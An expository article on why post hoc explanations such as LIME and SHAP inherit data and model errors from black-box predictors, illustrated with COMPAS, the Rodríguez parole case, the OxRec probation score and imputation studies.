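# Troubleshooting black-box models when the data are faulty and the explanations carry the same errors

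## Black boxes, explanation models and the claim that there are two models to troubleshoot

Machine-learning models now score loan applicants, patients and defendants. Many of these models are too complicated for a person to follow, and others belong to companies that keep the calculation secret. Both kinds are called black boxes. A common way to find out why a black box made a bad prediction is to build a second model that explains the first, for instance by listing the inputs that pushed a score up or down. This practice goes back to the 1990s and has spread quickly since about 2016. Engineers use the explanation to look for the fault, which may be a mistyped entry, a batch of wrong labels or a bug in the code.

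The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining a black box can make troubleshooting harder. An overly complicated black box may have a flaw that nobody knows about, because such a model is difficult to troubleshoot. She writes that an explanation of the model is incomplete and may not help, and that "now we must troubleshoot two models rather than one". Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, a tutorial for data analysts, condense the argument to one sentence, labelled "double trouble".

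Troubleshooting a black box and its explanation model is more than twice the work of troubleshooting one model, because an engineer can't check each one separately. As Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, when the explanation model is sometimes wrong, it is hard to tell whether the black box or the explanation has made a mistake. Suppose a lender's black box refuses an applicant and the explanation puts most of the weight on the applicant's postcode. The black box may in fact use postcodes, in which case the explanation has exposed a fault. Or it may use something else, and the engineer could spend a week repairing a model that had nothing wrong with it. The opposite case is more troubling. If the black box does use the postcode but the explanation gives a sensible reason, such as high debts, nothing prompts anyone to look for the fault.

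Rudin argues the point about two models in two sentences of a commentary, with no experiment to show how much work the second model adds or how often it misleads people.

Those two sentences directly follow a passage about typing errors in COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and Rudin introduces troubleshooting as a "separate topic". The separation is reasonable, because a typing error spoils one record and leaves the model unchanged, whereas troubleshooting in her sense is the search for a flaw in the model itself. But an explanation model works from both the record as entered and the black box as trained, and in the usual methods it has no independent access to the applicant's true circumstances or to what later happened. Any fault in the record or the black box is therefore part of what the explanation is built from.

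### The terms

The difference between the two senses of "black box" matters when looking for a fault. Rudin points out that if a model is complicated but open, the investigator at least knows its variables and form. If the model is proprietary, the investigator may not even be able to run it on a test case. COMPAS seems to be secret but not complicated, since Rudin reads its documentation as describing a model that people could interpret if its owner published it. The explanation methods described below need to run the black box many times on altered inputs, so an outsider who cannot run the model cannot use them in the ordinary way.

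An interpretable model is one whose form its designers have restricted so that a person can read how it reaches each prediction. The suitable restriction depends on the field. It may limit the number of variables, require that the score never falls as a certain input rises, or require that the inputs contribute separately and add up. Rudin's example for reoffending consists of only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors; for everybody else it predicts no arrest. A learning algorithm produced these rules from data, so errors in the data can make the rules wrong. Rudin and colleagues point out that an interpretable model lets users decide whether to trust it, and they may well decide not to.

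A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. The explanation model is that procedure together with any simple model it fits. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) distinguishes explaining a black box afterwards from building a model that is not a black box, and repeats the common warning that an explanation approximates the black box's logic and may be unfaithful to it.

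Fidelity measures an explanation model's faithfulness by how closely its outputs agree with the black box's outputs. It does not measure whether those outputs are correct. If the black box predicts that a healthy patient has pneumonia, an explanation with high fidelity reproduces that prediction. Rudin argues that fidelity can never be perfect, because an explanation that matched the black box completely would make the black box unnecessary. The argument is sound for an explanation that has to replace the black box in every case. It does not apply to an explanation of a single case, which can match the black box's output exactly for that case and still be a poor guide to how the black box treats other cases.

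An explanation in this sense is also about a model, not the world. Rudin makes this distinction in passing, and others have since pressed it much harder. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that scientists who explain a model to learn about the phenomenon behind it do not achieve that aim, even when the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. An engineer looking for a bug has the more modest aim of learning about the model. But a data fault is a mismatch between the data and the world, so the engineer eventually has to bring in knowledge that neither model contains.

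### How an explanation model works

The idea that an explanation is itself a model comes in its clearest form from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who define an explanation model as any interpretable approximation of the original. They showed that six existing methods shared one form, a sum with a separate term for each input:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

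Each $z'_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is present and 0 if absent, and $\phi_i$ is the share of the prediction that the method assigns to that input. Explanations that give every input such a number are called feature attributions. Two methods for finding these numbers recur in the literature on debugging.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, finds them by regression. The procedure starts from the case to be explained, $x$, and makes a large number of altered copies. For a text, an altered copy is the same text with some of the words taken out; for an image, it has some patches greyed out. The black box $f$ scores every copy. LIME then fits a simple linear model $g$ to those scores, and copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. In symbols, it looks for the $g$ that minimises

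$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $z$ is an altered copy in the form the black box accepts, $z'$ is the same copy written as a string of ones and zeros, $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off with distance. The term $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity; for text, Ribeiro and colleagues simply cap the number of words that may have a non-zero weight.

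This formula does not include the true outcome. An ordinary regression learns from observed labels, but here the labels are the black box's own outputs, whether or not they are correct. The user must also choose the distance, the width $\sigma$, the cap on the number of words and the number of copies. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where the black box is highly non-linear even close to $x$, there may be no faithful linear fit, and they suggest estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user with the explanation.

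The other method, SHAP, rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. Write $v(S)$ for the prediction one would expect knowing only the inputs in the set $S$. With $F$ as the set of all inputs, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

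The bracket is the change in the expected prediction when input $i$ becomes known. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$, so that $\phi_i$ is an average over every order in which one might learn the inputs. The shares obey a sum rule:

$$\sum_{i} \phi_i = f(x) - E[f(z)]$$

They add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

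In an invented example, a lender's model gives an average risk of 0.30. For one applicant, the model's expected risk is 0.40 given only income, 0.50 given only debts, and 0.80 given both. Income adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.20. Debts add 0.20 if they come first and 0.40 if they come second, so their share is 0.30. The two shares sum to 0.50, the difference between 0.30 and 0.80, and would do so even if the applicant's true risk were 0.10.

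Lundberg and Lee proved that, within the additive form, only the Shapley value satisfies three conditions together. The first is the sum rule, which they call local accuracy. The second is that an absent input gets a share of zero. The third, consistency, requires that an input's share does not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. The theorem does not guarantee that SHAP gives *the* right explanation, though it is sometimes read that way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, points out that the proof takes the function $v$ as given and that the choice of $v$ has consequences of its own.

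Most models will not run with a blank input, so somebody has to decide how to represent an input that is treated as unknown. The usual method, as *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) describes it, is to fill the blank with values sampled at random from the training data. The cases that supply these values are called the background data. The training data can therefore affect a SHAP explanation in two ways, because the black box learned from them and because they define the average against which the method compares the applicant. Filling the blanks without regard to the known inputs also assumes that the inputs are independent, which income and debts rarely are.

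The sum runs over every subset of the inputs, and with twenty inputs there are already more than a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed an approximation, Kernel SHAP, which turns out to be LIME's regression with a particular set of weights and no complexity penalty. LIME's own weights are a matter of judgement, and its numbers need not add up to the prediction. For a linear model with independent inputs no approximation is necessary, because the Shapley value reduces to

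$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

On the right-hand side, the weight $w_i$ comes from training, the value $x_i$ from the record being explained, and the average $E[x_i]$ from the background data.

The most familiar explanation for images is the saliency map, which colours each pixel according to how strongly it affects the network's output. It shows which region matters but not how the network uses it. Rudin and colleagues compare this to an estate agent who says that a price is based on the roof and the backyard but will not say how.

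### Four places where a fault can enter

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts the bugs of a machine-learning system by their source. It defines a bug as any contamination of the learning or prediction process that makes the model predict wrongly or learn associations that lead to errors. The three categories are data contamination (in the training data), model contamination (in the model's parameters or code) and test-time contamination (in the record being scored). A second model adds another possible source of error. In the table, $\theta$ stands for the parameters that the black box $f$ learns in training.

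| Where the fault enters | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every bird in the training photographs has blue sky behind it; some labels are wrong | Training arrives at a bad $\theta$ |
| Model parameters or code | A coding bug resets trained weights to their starting values | $f$ runs with a $\theta$ that training did not produce |
| Record being scored | A clerk mistypes an age; an image comes from a source unlike the training set | $f$ receives a bad or unfamiliar $x$ |
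| Explanation model | The background data come from the wrong population; LIME makes too few copies | $g$ misdescribes $f$, and the prediction stays the same |

Adebayo and colleagues warn that their scheme may not capture a bug with several causes. Their test-time category also combines two situations that a debugger would want to separate. A mistyped age is a false value, while an X-ray from a new machine may be an accurate record that differs from anything in the training set. Their experiments used unfamiliar inputs, not typing errors, so evidence about clerical mistakes has to come from elsewhere.

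Unlike the other faults, a fault in the explanation model cannot make a prediction wrong. It does harm by leading the engineer to look for the problem in the wrong place, or by making a faulty black box appear to work correctly.

Defenders of explanations would accept that risk in order to find the other faults, and their position has some support. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) reports, from earlier work on deployed systems, that the people who use explanations are mostly engineers and scientists debugging their models. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from a well-known collection of newsgroup posts. A classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism scored 94% on held-out data, but LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of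 them in the atheism class. The accuracy figure could not have revealed this, because the held-out posts had the same quirk. This is a single example, chosen by LIME's inventors, and it worked because anyone can see that "Posting" has no connection with religion. Readers have no such clue when a false value appears in a variable that ought to matter, such as age.

Rudin and Carlson grant that an explanation sometimes makes it clear that a network misclassified an object because it relied on a completely different part of the image. Rudin also describes a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, and allows that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed the problem. So the disagreement is over how often explanations help and at what risk, and evidence has to settle three questions. Does an error in the data or the model pass into the explanation? If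 it does, does the explanation reveal the error to the person looking for it, or only repeat it in a plausible form? Would that person do better with a model they can read directly?

On this last point, the most disputed figures concern accuracy, because a readable model is a poor substitute if it predicts much worse. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared the options using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black box reached 0.917, an interpretable additive model fitted directly to the outcomes reached 0.900, and a predictor built from the black box's SHAP explanations reached 0.895. The study concludes, in reply to Rudin, that the readable model did lose some accuracy and that the explanations conveyed nearly as much about the task as the readable model did. But a high AUC against recorded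 outcomes does not protect against errors in those records, and the comparison does not show whether a person would find a bad label sooner with the additive model or with the black box and its explanation.

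## How faulty data reach a black box's output, and why they are hard to see

A record error affects one person and does not change the model, so anyone who knows the true facts should be able to find it and have it corrected. *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), by Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer working with the Legal Aid Society of New York City, describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who knew the true facts. Police arrested him at sixteen for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction and had a job and a place to live waiting outside. In July 2016 the parole board turned him down, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct".

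COMPAS is a suite of scores, and this one concerned behaviour in prison, not reoffending. New York's version used two pieces of information about discipline, the official record and the answer to question 19, where an evaluator judges whether the person appears "to have notable disciplinary issues". A member of staff had ticked "yes" for Rodríguez. The question calls for an opinion, so the answer was not a typing error, but it is hard to reconcile with ten years with a clean disciplinary record.

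Rodríguez could not run the software, and its owner treated the weights as a trade secret. But he had been in prison long enough to know men with similar backgrounds who would show him their results. One man's form matched his own in everything but question 19. Then staff reassessed another prisoner and changed only his answer to that question, from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. Rodríguez had worked out by hand the idea behind LIME, which is to change an input and see how the output changes, but he had a handful of cases instead of thousands and could not choose them.

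Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) write in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that he could not get the decision changed because he could not demonstrate that the error had affected his score. But according to Wexler, the man's evidence convinced the prison's rehabilitation coordinator, who agreed in writing that the answer should change, yet nobody redid the form. He filed a formal grievance, and in January 2017 he went back before the board with the same score.

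He never had the calculation for his own case. The score that fell from 8 to 1 was someone else's. In a plain weighted sum, changing one answer moves everyone's raw score by the same amount, but this may not hold in a model where answers interact, and no outsider could tell which kind of model this was. In a shorter piece, partly reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Wexler also attributes the prisoner's difficulty to the missing weights. The board released him anyway, after one commissioner emphasized how young he was at the time of the crime. The score therefore did not decide the outcome by itself, and nobody can tell whether the board would have released him six months earlier with a correct one.

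### How many forms contain an error

Rudin turns cases like this into a general argument against complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, she writes, and if people mistype 1% of entries then more than half of all surveys will contain a mistake. If each of $n$ entries is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 130$ this comes to 73%, so her "more than half" is an understatement. The weak point is $n$, because Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS and trades as equivant, says that most of the questionnaire has nothing to do with the risk score. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 statement about a different group's article, describes most of the 137 items as "needs factors" and puts the number of inputs to the risk assessment at six.

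Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) accept part of this in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, a rejoinder to the company and other commentators. They put the number of items behind the score for violent reoffending at 26 or fewer. Judging by the company's documentation, 26 and six might both be right. For the violent score, the software first combines answers into three subscales: history of violence (nine items), history of noncompliance (five), and vocation and education (twelve). It then adds the subscales to two terms for age. The figure of six probably counts terms at this second stage, although the published equation for the violent score has only five. Since people fill in answers, not subscales, 26 is the better count for estimating mistakes.

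| Entries that can affect the score | Where the count comes from | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A short rule list using age, sex and prior offences | 3% |
| 6 | The company's count of inputs | 6% |
| 26 | Questionnaire items behind the violent score | 23% |
| 130 | Rudin's original count | 73% |
| 137 | The whole questionnaire | 75% |

The correction cuts the original figure by about two-thirds, but 23% would still be a disturbing proportion of forms in a system that helps decide who stays in jail.

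The other two assumptions are that 1% of entries are wrong and that errors are independent. The 1% is a supposition, not a measurement of COMPAS forms. Mistakes probably cluster, which lowers the number of people affected. If one clerk in ten gets a tenth of their entries wrong and the others make no mistakes, the average error rate is still 1%. But on a form of 130 items, only about 10% of people now have an error, and nearly all of them had their forms entered by that clerk. Rudin and colleagues overstate the effect when they suggest that a 1% rate could put multiple wrong entries on almost every form of a hundred or more questions. With independent errors, the chance of two or more is 26% for 100 items and 40% for 137.

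A count of errors also doesn't measure their size. For example, two scores might each be a weighted sum running from 0 to 10, with the weight spread evenly over the inputs, and a wrong entry might move its input from one end of its range to the other. With three inputs, an error shifts the score by 3.3 points, but only 3% of people have one. With 130 inputs, most people have an error, but each error shifts the score by less than a tenth of a point. Adding up the sizes of each person's shifts gives an average of 0.1 points per person in both systems. The three-input score is riskier for a person near a cut-off, because a single error can move the score across it.

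By this reasoning, a long questionnaire could even be safer than a short one, but only if its weights are spread evenly. The prisoners' comparisons suggest that the misconduct score's weights were far from even, since one answer accounted for seven points out of ten. A long form with a few dominant questions has many places for a mistake, and a mistake on one of those questions can badly distort the score.

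The argument still holds for finding the error. Rodríguez noticed the one in his case only after the board had refused him. Someone checking three entries will probably spot a wrong one, but may well miss it among 137 without knowing which ones count. Even someone who knows the answers are right cannot check how the score was calculated from them. The practitioner's guide to COMPAS prints an equation in which age has a constant weight, but data from Broward County in Florida did not fit it. When Rudin and colleagues pointed this out, the company called the equation an informal description. The company also says that every agency using its instruments has full access to the variables and the scoring process, but the person being scored does not have that access.

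Errors that favour the person scored are even harder to find, because that person has no reason to complain. Rudin and colleagues searched public records in Broward County and found people with long histories of violence and low scores. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon, had a violence score of 1, the lowest possible. According to the documentation, a criminal record can only raise the score, so they argue that such results should be impossible unless someone entered the inputs wrongly or left them out. They admit they cannot tell whether each low score was an error or, if it was, whether the cause was data entry, calculation or something else.

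They also describe a Californian case with a known cause. Someone entered a defendant's criminal history as much shorter than it was, the court released him before trial, and he killed a bystander. The scoring system was very simple. A simple system has fewer entries that can go wrong, and each is easier to check, but someone still has to check them.

### When the fault is in the training data

A fault in the training examples changes the model's parameters, so it can affect everyone the model scores afterwards. It also tends to be harder to recognize than an error in one person's data, because the people affected can't point to a wrong answer on their own forms.

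Missing values are a common source of faulty data. Many databases require a number in every field, so staff enter a code such as 999 when they don't know a patient's age. If 20 of 1,000 patients have this code and the rest have an average age of 40, the average of the column rises to 59. A linear model fitted to the column uses the codes as if they were real ages, which shifts its weight on age and changes its predictions for the other patients too.

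A model built from decision trees can absorb the codes more neatly, which makes the fault harder to find. It can split the patients at, say, age 150 and treat those above as a separate group. Suppose staff mostly failed to record the age of people who arrived unconscious. That group has a higher death rate, so the code improves the predictions. But if a software update later stores unknown ages as 0, the model will score unconscious adults as newborn babies.

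How much damage wrong labels do depends on their pattern. If a tired radiologist marks some healthy lungs as diseased and some diseased lungs as healthy, and the mistakes are unrelated to anything in the images, they partly cancel out when a model learns from thousands of cases. But a model will learn the error if a clinic consistently records one condition as another.

A dataset can also be misleading when all its labels and inputs are correct. In a well-known example, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. X-rays carry traces of where they were taken, such as the metal tokens that technicians place near the edge of the picture. The researchers found that a network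 could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the images. From this difference alone, a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient achieves an AUC of about 0.86 without using any medical information.

### Why ordinary testing misses shared errors

The standard check on a model is to set aside part of the data before training and measure accuracy on that part afterwards. This catches a model that has only memorised its examples, but it misses a fault that runs through the whole dataset. Engineers usually choose the part to set aside at random so that it will resemble the rest, and a good random split therefore contains the same kinds of errors in about the same proportion.

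In symbols, let $y$ be the true answer and $\tilde{y}$ the recorded one. A held-out test estimates the first of these quantities, and the user cares about the second:

$$\Pr[f(x) = \tilde{y}] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr[f(x) = y]$$

Consider a yes-or-no diagnosis where 10% of the recorded labels are wrong. Suppose first that the errors are scattered at random and that the model gives the true answer 95% of the time. It agrees with the record when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

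$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

The test makes the model look worse than it is, and the low score gives the engineer a reason to examine the data. Suppose instead that all the wrong labels come from one clinic, which always records the opposite of the truth, and that the model has learned to reproduce each clinic's records 95% of the time. Measured accuracy is 95%. True accuracy is 95% on nine-tenths of the patients and 5% on the rest, which comes to 86%. The two figures are the reverse of the earlier ones, so the test now makes the model look better than it is, and nothing in the result suggests a problem.

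The X-ray study shows the same thing with real data. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.93 on held-out images from those sources and 0.82 on images from a third, Indiana University. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, they resampled the training data to make pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. The network then performed better on the held-out images than it did with a balanced sample, but not on the Indiana images. An engineer who saw only the held-out results would have concluded that the unbalanced data produced the better model.

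Testing on data from somewhere else is therefore a stronger check, though not a complete one. The researchers found no significant drop in performance in two of their five comparisons between home and outside hospitals. An outside hospital may also share the fault, for example if it uses the same equipment or the same mistaken coding rule.

### Two failures in public use

Outside evidence sometimes reveals a black box's error. Rudin lists among the harms of black boxes a machine-learning model that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe during the 2018 California wildfires. The readings came from BreezoMeter, a private company whose figures Google displayed. They described the air as good while other sources rated it dangerous and ash was settling on people's cars.

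The cause does not appear to be public. The sensors feeding the model may have been too sparse or too slow to register the smoke (a record error), the training data may have contained too few days like those (a training-data error), or the code may have had a bug (a model error). Each would need a different repair. The case is often cited in arguments about black boxes. It shows that a secret model can be badly wrong about something a person could check by looking out of the window, but it is not evidence that bad data were to blame.

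Far more is known about the failure of OxRec, a score that Dutch probation officers have used since 2018 to estimate whether a suspect or offender will commit another crime. They use it about 44,000 times a year, according to Metro's news report *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026). Inspectors began examining it in January 2025, and the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) that OxRec had not produced one correct prediction since its introduction.

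Some of the problems were in the software. The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, and had given drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the published model's 0.571. The other problems were in the data. The weights were based on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, and the Dutch service defined eleven of the thirteen variables differently. The Swedish data counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. An officer could therefore fill in the form correctly and still enter a value that did not match the definition behind the weight.

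Serious mental illness was a worse case because the form had no place to record it. The software treated everyone as free of psychosis and similar conditions, so it underestimated the risk of people who had them. The designers had also removed migration background by giving everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migrant, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners were migrants. Filling a gap with an average can be reasonable when estimating the risk of a whole population, but here it gives every individual a wrong value, because each person either is a migrant or is not.

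The inspectors ran the calculation with and without the faults for every possible combination of inputs. For general reoffending, the faults put 21% of the combinations in the wrong risk category, and about two-thirds of those were too low. For violent reoffending, the figure was 6%. Metro reported the larger figure as "about a quarter" of the advice given, which goes beyond the evidence because the simulation covered possible inputs, not real people, and some combinations are much more common than others. The inspectors did not investigate how often officers or judges had followed a wrong score, and their percentages combine the effects of the software faults and the data faults.

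This lasted for seven years, even though the service had commissioned a test on Dutch cases around the time of the launch. In that test, the model separated reoffenders from others less well than in Sweden, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.75, and it overestimated the risk. The developer responded by lowering everyone's result in the same way and left the Swedish weights alone. That brought the average closer to the truth but did not remove the mismatched definitions, and no regular testing followed. Officers also had little encouragement to trust their own doubts. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* cites an internal podcast in which officers were told that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin.

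OxRec's formula was public, so it was not a black box. The formula was also simple enough that Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use it in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* to ask where classical statistics ends and artificial intelligence begins. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, Professor Gijs van Dijck published an article in 2020 warning that using OxRec could lead to ethnic profiling, but the probation service judged that there was no discrimination and took no action. The software faults also went unnoticed until the inspection, which suggests that a readable model won't be corrected just because it can be. But when the inspectors examined the program, they could compare its 0.512 with the 0.571 in the scientific paper and see that one of them was wrong, whereas Rodríguez could compare his score only with other prisoners' forms.

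## How the same errors pass into the explanation

The Dutch inspectors found OxRec's wrong weight because they could read the formula. An engineer with a black box usually has only its outputs and an explanation of them, and one line of algebra shows how much of the black box's error the explanation inherits. Let $y$ be the true answer for a case, $f(x)$ the black box's output and $g(x)$ the explanation model's output. Then

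$$y - g(x) = \bigl[y - f(x)\bigr] + \bigl[f(x) - g(x)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the black box's error, and the second is the difference between the black box and the explanation. Fidelity measures only the second, so an explanation model with perfect fidelity reproduces all of the black box's error. A less faithful model could be closer to the truth, but only by luck.

SHAP doesn't allow even that luck. The sum rule makes the second bracket zero for the case being explained, so the shares contain all of that error. The Shapley formula also shows where the error goes. Suppose the black box's output is the true probability plus an error, $f = p + e$. The formula only adds, subtracts and averages outputs, so

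$$\phi_i(f) = \phi_i(p) + \phi_i(e)$$

Each input's share is the sum of a correct part and part of the error, but the display shows only the total. If income gets a share of 0.20, the engineer can't tell from that number how much of it, if any, comes from the error.

Janssen, Wollschläger and colleagues built a workflow for scoring explanations of models that predict molecular properties. On two physics-based datasets, the explanations reliably captured what the models predicted, but they meaningfully reflected the properties themselves only when the models were highly accurate.

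### A wrong or missing value in one record

An invented risk score adds 0.3 for each prior offence and subtracts 0.05 for each year of age. The average person in the background data has 3 prior offences and is 40 years old. If the two inputs are treated as independent, each input's share is again its weight times its distance from the average. The table shows three versions of the record for a 30-year-old with 2 prior offences.

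| | Correct record | Clerk types 12 for 2 | Offences missing, software fills in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences shown | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Share of prior offences | −0.3 | +2.7 | 0 |
| Share of age | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Score minus average score | +0.2 | +3.2 | +0.5 |

The typing error raises the score by 3.0 and turns a mild point in the person's favour into the main reason for a high score. The shares add up correctly in every column, so checking the sum rule does not reveal the error.

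This error is fairly easy to catch. The explanation lists prior offences first, with the value 12 beside it, and the person concerned, or anyone with the court file, can see that the value is wrong. A printout of the record would also show the 12, but the ranking in the explanation shows which entry to check first. The ranking helps less when the wrong value is plausible. If a clerk types a 34-year-old's age as 43, age's share changes from +0.3 to −0.15, and neither number would make a reviewer suspicious.

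The missing value is harder to notice because its share is exactly zero. An input also gets a zero if the model gives it no weight, or if the person really is average. A reader who sees the zero will probably conclude that prior offences did not matter in this case. For someone with 12 real offences and a blank field, that conclusion hides a share of 2.7. *Feature Importance Metrics in the Presence of Missing Data* (von Kleist, Wendland and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions: how important an input would be if everyone had a full set of measurements, and how important it is given the measurements that people actually take. The zero is a fair answer to the second question, since the blank field neither raised nor lowered this score relative to the average, but most readers of an explanation probably have the first in mind.

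In a linear model, a wrong value leaves the shares of the other inputs alone. This is no longer true when inputs interact. Suppose a score is the product of two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose averages are $m_1$ and $m_2$. The Shapley formula then gives

$$\phi_2 = (x_2 - m_2)\,\frac{x_1 + m_1}{2}$$

If $m_1$ is 3 and a clerk again types 12 instead of 2 in $x_1$, the fraction rises from 2.5 to 7.5. The share of $x_2$ triples, although the clerk entered $x_2$ correctly. A reviewer who checks $x_2$ because of its large share will find nothing wrong with it.

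Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, warn that small, realistic changes to a case can change its SHAP values a lot. Their test generates counterfactuals, which are altered copies of a case that would receive a different outcome, keeps those closest to the original case, and measures how much each input's SHAP value changes. Typing errors may not change the outcome, so the test can show how much SHAP values may change but not how often typing errors would change them.

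### Filling in many missing values

Missing values rarely affect just one record. In *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) study imputation, or filling gaps with estimates, in both the training data and the cases to be explained. They measure an input's importance across a dataset by its average absolute Shapley value. For a linear model with one input, they prove that cases filled with the column average add nothing to this figure.

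They add that gaps in the training data could raise the importance by changing the slope of the fitted line. But in a regression with one input, filling the gaps with the average reduces the covariance and the variance by the same factor, so the slope is the same as in a fit to the complete cases. If values are missing at random, any change in the slope is due to chance. In a large dataset with 40% of the values missing, the input should therefore lose about 40% of its importance.

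This one-input theory predicts poorly when a model has several inputs. If the software fills in averages, the theory predicts that an input's importance will fall by three-quarters as the proportion of missing values rises from 20% to 80%. In data on Californian housing, the importance of median income fell only from around 0.15 to 0.13 over that range.

The experiments used four public datasets: Californian housing, diabetes, images of handwritten digits, and types of glass. Vo and colleagues deleted values at random, tried six imputation methods, and also gave the incomplete data directly to XGBoost, a tree-based learning algorithm that accepts gaps. For the housing and diabetes data they compared the error in the predictions with the error in the Shapley values. Their standard for the Shapley values was a linear regression fitted to the complete data. These are some of the mean squared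 errors for Californian housing with 20% of the values missing:

| Treatment of the gaps | Prediction error | Shapley error |
|---|---|---|
| missForest (predicts gaps with random forests) | 0.174 | 0.061 |
| XGBoost, no filling | 0.223 | 0.354 |
| DIMV (estimates gaps from a normal distribution) | 0.239 | 0.054 |
| MICE (estimates gaps by repeated regressions) | 0.239 | 0.077 |
| Column average | 0.254 | 0.175 |

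Lower prediction error evidently does not guarantee lower error in the Shapley values. Among the imputation methods, though, the disagreement between the two measures is modest. missForest's prediction error was 27% lower than DIMV's, but its Shapley error was 13% higher. On the digit images, missForest imputed the missing values most accurately and also had the lowest Shapley error at every missing rate.

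Vo and colleagues conclude that using XGBoost directly on incomplete data can seriously affect explainability. Their comparison can't establish this, because they judged XGBoost, a tree-based model, against the Shapley values of a linear model, and the two would differ even with no data missing. On the housing data, XGBoost's Shapley error barely changed between 20% and 80% missing (0.354 and 0.346), which suggests that most of the error came from the difference in model type. On the diabetes data it rose from 0.063 to 0.224, so the missing data probably did contribute there. The results also call for caution because all seven methods predicted Californian housing slightly better with 80% of the values missing than with 40%, which is hard to explain.

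In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) used XGBoost throughout to predict the quality of 1,599 red wines from their measurements. The prediction error was 0.41 with complete data and 0.48 after they deleted 40% of the values at random and filled the gaps with column averages. They regard the error as little affected, although it rose by 17%. The explanation suffered more, because filling in averages drastically understated the importance of alcohol, though it was still among the most important inputs. Replacing an unusually strong or weak wine's alcohol content with the average removes the cases that show the effect of alcohol most clearly.

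Filling in averages also made the confidence intervals around the importance figures narrower than they were with complete data. After losing 40% of the data, an engineer would see a smaller effect with less apparent uncertainty. Golchian and Wright recommend multiple imputation instead, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values, fits models to every version and pools the results. On the wine data, this reduced the prediction error to 0.42 and widened the intervals, as they should be when data are missing. In simulations, missForest tended to overstate the importance of the important inputs. Golchian and Wright suggest that this is because it used the outcome to fill the gaps, which would add information about the outcome to the inputs.

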